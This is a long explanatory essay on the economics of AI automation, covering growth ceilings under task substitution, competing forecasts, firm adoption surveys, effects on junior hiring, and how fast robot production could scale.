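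Now let AI do a share *f* of the tasks for nothing, in unlimited amounts. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on *yᵢ* is negative, so the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero. More of them no longer adds anything. All the workers move to the other tasks, which gives each of those *ωᵢL*/(1−*f*) workers. Putting this back into the equation gives

*Y*/*L* = (1−*f*)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the most that output per worker can reach without progress on the remaining tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so output is multiplied by 1/(1−*f*) twice. If half the tasks become free, the other half get twice as many workers, which doubles output. Output doubles again because the economy can partly substitute the free tasks for the scarce ones.

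| Share of tasks that become free | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 62.4% (all cognitive work) | 2.7 times | 7 times | 133 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

Sceptics can point to the first row. At σ = 0.5, AI could do a fifth of all work at no cost and output per worker would rise by less than 60%, once. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.6% a year, after which the extra growth stops. And real AI isn't free. In the extreme scenario it affects 30% of work and makes it 2.2 times as productive. The same equation gives an increase of 23% for that, whereas free work would have doubled output. (The model's GDP gain is larger, at 32%, because firms also install more capital.)

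Those who expect rapid automation can point to the bottom row. Automating each further task raises the ceiling by more than the last, and going from 90% to 99% would multiply it by another hundred. A forecaster who expects AI to do nearly everything should therefore expect growth far outside historical experience, and modest effects from automating the first fifth of tasks would be poor evidence against that forecast. The two sides can agree on the formula and still calculate ceilings that differ by a factor of sixty, because they disagree about *f*.

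The third row matters most for office work. Even if AI did every cognitive task at no cost, output per worker would rise only about sevenfold at σ = 0.5. The 200-fold rise in world output that the AI Futures Project gives for the 2030s would require about 93% of all tasks to become free, including a great deal of physical work. But the bottleneck argument rules out much less than some of its proponents suppose, because a sevenfold rise within ten years would still mean growth of more than 20% a year.

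The elasticity of 0.5 is also questionable. It traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the ceiling disappears, because enough of the free tasks can replace the scarce ones. The elasticity may rise over time. A bank that can't automate a signature this year might redesign the loan over ten years so that nobody needs to sign, and an elasticity measured over a short period wouldn't reflect that change.

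The formula implies that workers' pay rises along with output for as long as they have tasks that only people can do. Free tasks earn no income, so workers receive all the income from the scarce ones. The formula gives no reason to expect pay to keep rising if those tasks run out.

### Why other models give such different answers

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. He adds up the cost savings on the tasks AI affects, weighted by their importance, much as in the multiplication above, but he assumes that AI affects few tasks and is adopted gradually. He gets a GDP gain of about 0.7–1.6% over a decade, according to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026). In Anthropic's modest scenario, the gain is 1.6% by 2030. Its substantial scenario corresponds to what banks and consultancies predicted in 2023, typically around 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth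 a year. Most of the gap between these figures comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI affects and how soon, not from a deep theoretical dispute.

The models with explosive growth have a different structure, in which more of the inputs affect one another. In Epoch AI's GATE model, output from automation pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead fix the path of automation in advance. Their model lets AI raise spending on research, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 in the extreme scenario, partly because research doesn't improve the AI. They acknowledge that any gains from AI improving itself must be included in the assumed gain per task. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

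*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an earlier paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models the full course of automation, with machines taking over increasingly complex tasks. Wages can keep rising if the complexity of human work has no upper limit, because people always have something left to do. If there is a limit, wages eventually collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces the supply of capital. Much of the disagreement about wages in the 2030s is about whether such a limit exists, and data from the first few years of automation can hardly settle it.

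### If nobody can afford the output

Korinek and colleagues leave out several factors that could greatly change their results. They assume no rapid progress in robots, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out financial crises and politics. Brown mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development as obstacles that none of the scenarios includes. Perhaps the most serious omission is that lost wages never reduce spending in the model.

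In March 2026, Chen, an engineer at New York University, built a stress test of how automation could reduce consumer spending. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves money, but the workers then spend less and other firms lose sales. Under pressure, those firms automate too. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47–65% of consumer spending and hold the jobs most exposed to AI. In the scenario with rapid AI progress and no government response, consumption falls by 5–12% over ten years, compared with a 5% fall in the recession of 2007–2009.

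This is a stress test, not a forecast. Chen ran the model 2,000 times with varying inputs, and in the median run new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. About 14% of runs produced a crisis, but that figure depends on the input ranges Chen chose and is not the probability of a real crisis. Some of Chen's assumptions make a crisis more likely, especially that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, when studies suggest 30–40 cents. The proof in the main text also contradicts the paper's stated conclusion, because it implies that faster displacement makes the economy *more* stable. The exact threshold for a downward spiral therefore deserves little trust.

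These objections don't remove the underlying worry. At Chen's spending rates, 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of capital income, households spend $57 of every $100 of output without AI. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, that $100 of output becomes $132, and households spend $62. Consumption doesn't fall, because output grows so much, but the remaining purchases, mostly by investing firms and the government, have to rise from $43 to about $71. The boom can continue as long as investors keep building data centres and factories on that scale. If they stop, much of the extra output has no buyer, and workers could lose both the old jobs and the new ones.

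Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine the same dependence in terms of saving. Automation needs continual investment, and part of the money comes from workers' savings, which automation may shrink. They define *breakaway* as the point at which savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation. Before that point, rapid automation can undermine its own funding. The paper is pure theory and gives no date, but it shows that a highly automated economy needn't run out of funds just because most people have stopped earning. It also shows how total wages can shrink while average pay in the surviving jobs holds up or rises, which would make pay statistics for people in work misleadingly reassuring.

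Falling prices and government transfers would both help households. In Chen's simulations, the labour share falls towards zero unless a large transfer within six months keeps it above 40%.

### How much real work AI can do

The models take the number of tasks AI can do as given. The broadest direct evidence on that number comes from Mertens and colleagues, who had experienced workers rate AI answers and found steady improvement rather than sudden jumps. From the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, they kept those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote one or two concrete examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. The workers rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, with a 7 meaning that the manager could use the answer without edits.

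Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates ranged only from 50% for legal work to 69% for the written part of installation and repair work. If progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, the best models will produce usable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. The researchers regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

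An AI that succeeds at 70% of its tasks, roughly what the best models achieved on 90-minute tasks in late 2025, is more useful for helping a worker than for replacing one. If checking an answer takes 15 minutes and the worker redoes every failed task from scratch, the average task takes 42 minutes instead of 90. The worker is then about twice as productive, close to the gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario. At 95% success, the average task takes just under 20 minutes. Checking is the same bottleneck for a single worker as on the previous pages, because it takes 15 minutes however good the AI gets. This limits the gain to sixfold until the firm is willing to skip checking.

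The test made the work easier for the models in some ways. Every prompt contained all the information the task required, and no task involved opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues. Other limits put AI at a disadvantage, since the test covered models only up to the third quarter of 2025 and required answers under 700 words.

Two tests built from paid work show that AI performance depends heavily on whether the task is a single assignment or an entire project. OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025, has experts compare a model's work with a professional's on single assignments, such as a report or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. At publication, the experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025,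 gives agents entire freelance projects, including design, video and architecture. The best agent at the time completed about 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

Both are launch results for models that are now a year old, so they don't show what today's agents can do. The gap between them is still informative, because the models were of the same generation. Part of the gap arises because many of the freelance projects required visual skills that few office jobs need. But a project also requires the agent to work out what the client wants, handle several kinds of file and notice when something has gone wrong. These tasks make up a large part of an office job too, and in most firms the facts that Mertens and colleagues typed into each prompt are scattered across inboxes, old spreadsheets and employees' memories.

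## How fast firms and workers take up AI

A firm can take years to get from buying a capable model to needing fewer people. Among other steps, it has to give an AI agent access to facts held in inboxes and employees' memories.

### From a capable model to a smaller workforce

An insurer that wants AI agents to settle claims, for example, starts with a trial in which an agent handles a few hundred old claims and managers compare its decisions with those of the staff. If the results are good, engineers connect the agent to the claims database, the payment system and email, and decide what it may see and change. Managers then have to redesign the work, because the firm saves little if a person still reads every claim. Lawyers and regulators want to know who is responsible when the agent wrongly refuses to pay. After these steps, the insurer may hire fewer people or lay some off.

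A better model shortens the trial most, because it passes sooner. It also shortens the technical part of integration if it can use ordinary office software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Security reviews take about as long as before.

How soon a firm can redesign the work depends on how often the model fails. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested. If that pace continues, the failure rate on 90-minute tasks will fall from about 30% in late 2025 to 5% in 2031 or 2032, and to 1% between 2036 and 2039. A firm that can accept one bad answer in twenty could therefore stop checking every answer several years before a firm that can accept only one in a hundred.

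Settling liability can take longer still. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur less than once in 10,000 claims, the insurer needs about 30,000 claims in a row without a serious error. At 1,000 claims a day, that takes a month. A firm that makes 50 large decisions a year would need 600 years, so it has to rely on other firms' records or on a guarantee from the supplier. The count may also have to restart with each new model, so rapid progress could delay this step.

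Staff numbers often fall because firms don't replace people who leave. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, the workforce halves in about three years. A better AI model doesn't make people resign sooner, but it may save enough money that the firm decides to lay people off.

### Why adoption could take decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their four stages, each with its own limit on speed: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms begin to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

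Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. Productivity rose once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. If AI took as long as electricity, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its main effects would come in the 2060s.

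In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep improving fast, because the obstacles lie outside the model. They stress that they don't expect AI progress to stall. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, since earlier software had already made those parts quick. In law, the gains can cancel out, because neither client is better off if both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents.

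They also distinguish *deployment*, which makes a capability available, from *diffusion*, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

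People who hold this view often cite radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. The clinic is a single, unusually successful hospital, but its experience shows how wrong forecasters can be when they treat one skill, reading scans, as the whole job.

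The argument is meant to hold however good the models become, so the evidence that could refute it is adoption figures rather than benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in September 2025 that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That concession matters more now that METR has estimated the speed-up at Anthropic.

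Some readers of *AI as Normal Technology* object to its title rather than its timetable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI eventually automates most of what workers do, as Narayanan expects, comparing it to the internet badly understates the change.

### Why it could take years instead

Firms don't need new buildings to use AI agents that work on employees' own computers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by some of the people behind *AI 2027*, argues that AI is enough like a human assistant for people to fit it into their work without waiting for their employer. A hospital that buys software to predict sepsis needs meetings, a contract, IT experts and training sessions, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical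 decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that people who expect slow adoption have focused too much on the most cautious users.

The two camps' figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are too far apart for the surveys to be measuring the same thing. A doctor who consults ChatGPT is still employed as a doctor. Such informal use avoids the trial and the integration, but it doesn't change liability or the design of the job.

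Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, suggest in a podcast how AI could speed up the later steps too. An employee who needs software to connect a model to a task can ask the model to write it. ChatGPT could also review what its users have tried and tell them when it can now do something it used to get wrong. Competition would then put pressure on slow firms, because customers who can't tell two services apart will choose the cheaper one, and investors can buy a firm whose staff mostly pass work to AI and dismiss the staff. One of the two expects firms to keep paying engineers to review AI-written code, while the other thinks the reviewers will soon find nothing to correct.

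New firms can take up AI without redesigning old routines, but in many industries they would still need licences, capital and customers willing to switch. If new insurers took 3% of the established firms' business each year, they would have about a quarter of the market after nine years. The rest of the change would have to come from established firms copying them.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. Slow adoption by ordinary firms such as insurers would therefore do little to stop the events that lead to superintelligence. But it would count heavily against the claim that machines will do most paid work by 2035, unless a superintelligence removed the obstacles to adoption.

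### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By this they mean systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other tasks, and industries to hand over work slowly as they come to trust the systems. They also agreed that if strong AGI were built and in use within ten years, the result wouldn't be normal at all.

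The dispute is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce it by making models bigger, because the systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

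Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's newer forecast that AI will be able to replace an AI company's researchers in 2027. Such a system might still fall short of strong AGI, but in *AI 2027* strong AGI follows within months.

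### How many firms use AI

The best regular figures come from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks the bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new wording also covers uses such as marketing and bookkeeping, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

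The share of firms reporting AI use on the new question rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. Growth seems to have sped up since. A chart of the same series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* rises from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

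Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. On Willison's averages from the 22 October release, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Firms in that study expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22% within six months, and by July it had. The Federal Reserve notes that firms' plans also predicted adoption well in the first half of 2025.

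Other surveys give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of that gap is expected, because managers don't know everything their staff do and large firms employ more people. Because the estimates differ so much, the trend within one survey is more reliable than the level in any of them.

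Even the trend in AI use has misled people. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the share of American workers at firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, based on the old Census question. In another survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September. Growth in 2026 suggests that these declines were a pause or noise.

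Most of the use is shallow. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August survey of 2,473 owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of users had AI agents and 73% either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. These owners chose to attend a business course, so they are probably more eager than most to adopt AI.

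Big companies have gone further with agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may lag because firms pay for integration before they see savings, or the agents may be working on tasks that weren't holding the firms back.

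### Effects on output

Programming should be the easiest office job to automate, because the work is already digital and programmers like new tools. In a study of 802 developers, output about doubled. But MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

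If coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level while releases rose to only 1.3 times theirs, each release took more than twice as much coding. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or into internal tools that no customer downloads. The rest was probably held up at steps that AI had not made faster, such as review, testing and deciding what to build. The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand is also limited, since users have only so much time for new programs. Claims of a doubling in other office work deserve the same scrutiny, because a nearly threefold rise in coding activity came with only 30% more releases.

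The National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted from November 2025 to January 2026. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% saw none on employment. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, surveyed separately, expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives know their own hiring plans better than their staff do, but neither group has special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

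### Effects on jobs

Where AI reduces employment, firms seem to be skipping hires rather than laying people off. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from October 2026, found that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Six in ten of those using AI said they produced more without adding staff. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, two-thirds of the AI users in the Census study mainly used it to assist with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

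Fewer openings hurt people looking for their first job. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have followed young workers in payroll records. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This matches the survey evidence on skipped hires, and junior staff often do the short, well-specified tasks that AI does best.

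AI may not be the cause. People can do most of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train when their experienced colleagues are rarely in the office. Firms that allow remote work might therefore have become less willing to hire juniors even without AI. If remote work were the main cause, young workers should also be losing ground in jobs that people can do from home but that AI can't do well. The gap should widen as models improve, in both remote and in-person jobs, if AI were the main cause.

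Unemployment among recent graduates hasn't spiked either, which suggests that AI hasn't closed off many entry-level careers at once. This doesn't rule out the Stanford finding, because a would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop or goes back to university doesn't raise the unemployment rate. Overall, the evidence supports a modest fall in junior hiring in some occupations, with AI as a likely but unproven cause.

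### Where the present pace leads

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few non-users remain. On the simplest S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. In the Census series, this ratio rose from 0.21 in early November 2025 to 0.33 in late September 2026, a rate of 66% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, 96% of firms would use AI by mid-2035. At the slower rate implied by the rise from 18% to 22% in eight months, 89% would. Both projections assume every firm eventually adopts AI. If four in ten never do, the share will level off at 60%.

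In *AI 2040*, however, AI and robots do about 20% of all *work* by value in 2032 and 85% in 2035. The starting values in Anthropic's economic model imply that AI was involved in about 1.4% of American work in mid-2026 (10% of 14%). That is in line with the 0.5–3.5% of work hours given for generative AI in Narayanan's talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. The table shows how the share of work would grow if it followed the same S-curves as the share of firms.

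| Pace | Firms using AI in mid-2035 | AI does 20% of work | AI does 85% of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, November 2025 to late September 2026 | 96% | 2032 | 2038 |
| Census, November 2025 to July 2026 | 89% | 2034 | 2042 |
| *AI 2040* | Not given | 2032 | 2035 |

*AI 2040* requires adoption to continue at about its present pace until 2032, or a little over 25% faster if the slower Census figures are the better guide. Going from 20% to 85% would then take another six to eight years at the Census pace. The scenario allows three, so adoption in those years would have to be two to three times as fast as it is now.

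The calculation is generous to the scenario because a firm can become a user by paying for one chatbot subscription, which is much easier than moving most of its work to AI. Firms that use AI account for about a third of employment, and AI is involved in only about 4% of their work. If every other firm adopted AI to the same extent, it would be involved in only about 4% of all work. The share within each firm would have to rise about twentyfold to reach 85%.

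Evidence on how quickly that share is growing is mixed. In the four-country survey, executives' average use of AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in just under a year, which is roughly the pace assumed in the table. But Mint cites a tracker in which the share of working-age Americans using generative AI at work every day barely rose, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. The 1.4% also includes work in which AI only helps a person, whereas *AI 2040* refers to work that machines do. Much of the final increase to 85% would have to come from robots, because many jobs are physical.

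## Robots and the automation of physical work

Without robots, AI can't push employment as low as the fastest scenarios predict. If AI took over every cognitive job in Korinek and colleagues' model and nobody it displaced found other work, about 22% of American adults would still have a job. *AI 2040* puts the figure at 17% or 8%, depending on the account. Even 22% is probably too low, because the model classes nurses, dentists and shop assistants as cognitive workers, although they do much of their work by hand.

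Displaced office workers might also move into manual jobs. How long those jobs lasted would depend on how soon companies could build robots that did the same work for less, and how many they could build.

### How *AI 2027* gets its robots

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028. American plants make about a million cars a month, and the scenario assumes that a tenth of those plants could make 100,000 robots a month instead. The American and Chinese governments create special economic zones, where they waive the usual permits so that AI can build quickly. Robot production is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, including self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoid robots.

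In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. The AI supervises displaced workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, instructing them in every detail of building a factory. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

The scenario's precedent is the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making planes and tanks. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* cites Willow Run, a bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Scott Alexander writes in the same article that a superintelligence manages a similar switch in one year in the scenario, and admits that he is sceptical. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume about five times wartime speed, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

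Willow Run is famous because it succeeded, so it is an optimistic comparison. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), collected a broader set of cases. The last column below shows how long a tenfold rise in output would take at the wartime rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the war | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
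| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 1.5 years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.5 years |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 3.6 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |

A comment on Ben Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* gives a similar figure for combat aircraft, a tenfold rise in one to two years followed by about a doubling each year.

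In the slowdown ending, robot output has to rise from 100,000 to a million a month in less than five months. Five times the speed of the best wartime cases would be just enough. The historical figures are about right, but the forecast depends on the unprecedented fivefold speed-up. Ford also had an easier task in one respect, because it was copying a bomber that another company had already designed, whereas OpenBrain has to bring new robots and new factories into use at the same time.

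### Robots that build robots

An *industrial explosion* is a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that physical output doubles ever faster. The argument for expecting one is that growth today is limited by the supply of workers. A firm that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it, and it can't manufacture them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment only replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If robots could staff the second factory, its owners would have good reason to build a third and a fourth.

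*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers by monitoring them through cameras and microphones, advising each one and coordinating large projects. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers who took manual jobs would double it again. The estimate looks too high. The first two gains overlap, because the best firms are more productive partly because they have better staff. Adding workers without adding equipment also has limits, since twice as many builders can't put up twice as many buildings with the same number of cranes.

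In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The robots and factories can together make everything in the group, so no single robot has to copy itself. For example, one factory makes motors and another makes the machine tools that shape the motor parts. In the third stage, which forecasts for the mid-2030s don't depend on, atomic-scale machines do the building. Forethought bases its upper limit on speed on biology, where fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is limited because animals don't have to make industrial materials such as steel.

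### How long a doubling takes

Suppose that a group of factories would cost *K* to build again and makes new machines and buildings worth *Y* a year. It then needs *K*/*Y* years to produce its own replacement value. New factories start producing before that time is up, while old ones wear out, so a fuller formula is

doubling time = 0.69 / (*s* × *Y*/*K* − *d*)

Here *s* is the share of output that goes into new capacity, *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the factories cost $2 billion, make $1 billion of equipment a year, reinvest it all and never wear out, capacity doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, doubling takes 1.7 years. With the same wear and half the output going to consumers, it takes 4.6 years.

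Forethought applies the simple ratio to American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, so dividing capital by annual output gives about two years. (The note mistakenly gives these figures in billions, and one of its tables inverts the ratio, but the calculation is right.) Forethought shortens the estimate to a year or less, because robots could work day and night and superhuman managers might get two to four times as much out of the same machines.

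That ratio leaves out capital that manufacturers rely on but don't own, such as mines and power stations. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the same problem when they estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes more than its own weight in cars each year. The plant assembles steel, glass and electronics from other factories, and a self-copying economy would have to duplicate those factories too.

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots did the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, assuming no technology beyond the AI itself. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

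However, these rates apply to an economy already made up mostly of heavy industry. In Binder's simulation of the transition, today's economy takes several years to first double its output. Prices of physical goods rise at first, and more people may work in factories during the boom, so an industrial explosion could create manual jobs for some years before destroying them.

A robot can pay for itself in much less time than it takes the number of robots to double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. But its owner can use that money to build a second robot only while other firms have parts and factory space to sell. Forethought gets five months from a similar calculation and lengthens it to about a year, mainly to account for the cost of the new factories that a growing robot population needs.

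Ten doublings turn a million robots into about a billion, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. Growth might speed up as makers gain experience and robots get cheaper. Forethought guesses, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

| Growth | Time from a million robots to a billion |
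|---|---|
| One doubling a year throughout | 10 years |
| Two doublings a year throughout | 5 years |
| One a year at first; rate doubles after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One a year at first; rate doubles after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One a year at first; rate doubles after every doubling | 2 years |

The starting date matters just as much. If the millionth capable robot leaves the factory at the end of 2030, the billionth follows around the end of 2040 if the total doubles once a year, or around the end of 2035 if it doubles twice a year. Replacing America's 62 million or so manual workers would take far fewer robots than that. Six doublings from a million would be enough if every robot went to the United States and did one person's work. Between four and five would be enough if each worked around the clock and did the work of three people.

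In *AI 2040*, the permits for computing power that cap growth at one doubling a year also limit robots, because robots are of little use without chips to control them. The plan's fees on robots also make them more expensive. But one doubling a year is about as fast as Binder and Forethought think a fully automated economy could grow with present technology, so the cap would hardly slow the early build-up and would mainly prevent the later acceleration. This helps explain how a plan to slow AI down can still include the new apartment buildings that Rodriguez and Cox describe, built by large numbers of robots.

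### The state of robotics

The actual numbers are still tiny. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

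Denain and Rivière don't expect the six-month doubling to be a reliable guide. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are better evidence of real demand because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell basic models for about $1,600 and have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

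Factories have used robotic arms since the 1960s. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*.

Humanoid robots are already cheap enough that price is not the main obstacle. In August 2026, Binder put the price of the G1, a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500. He also reported that Tesla is aiming to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

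Robot makers' targets deserve caution. The American company Agility Robotics says it aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab factory. Denain and Rivière put its output at 150–500, at most 5% of the target. In an older example, General Motors was building a "factory of the future" in Michigan in 1985, which its chairman wanted to run without people. According to The Economist, the robots couldn't tell one car model from another or fit the bumpers properly, and GM eventually closed the plant.

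GM's robots followed fixed programs, but engineers now train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Binder reports that systems trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can increasingly make higher-level decisions, such as what a robot arm should do next.

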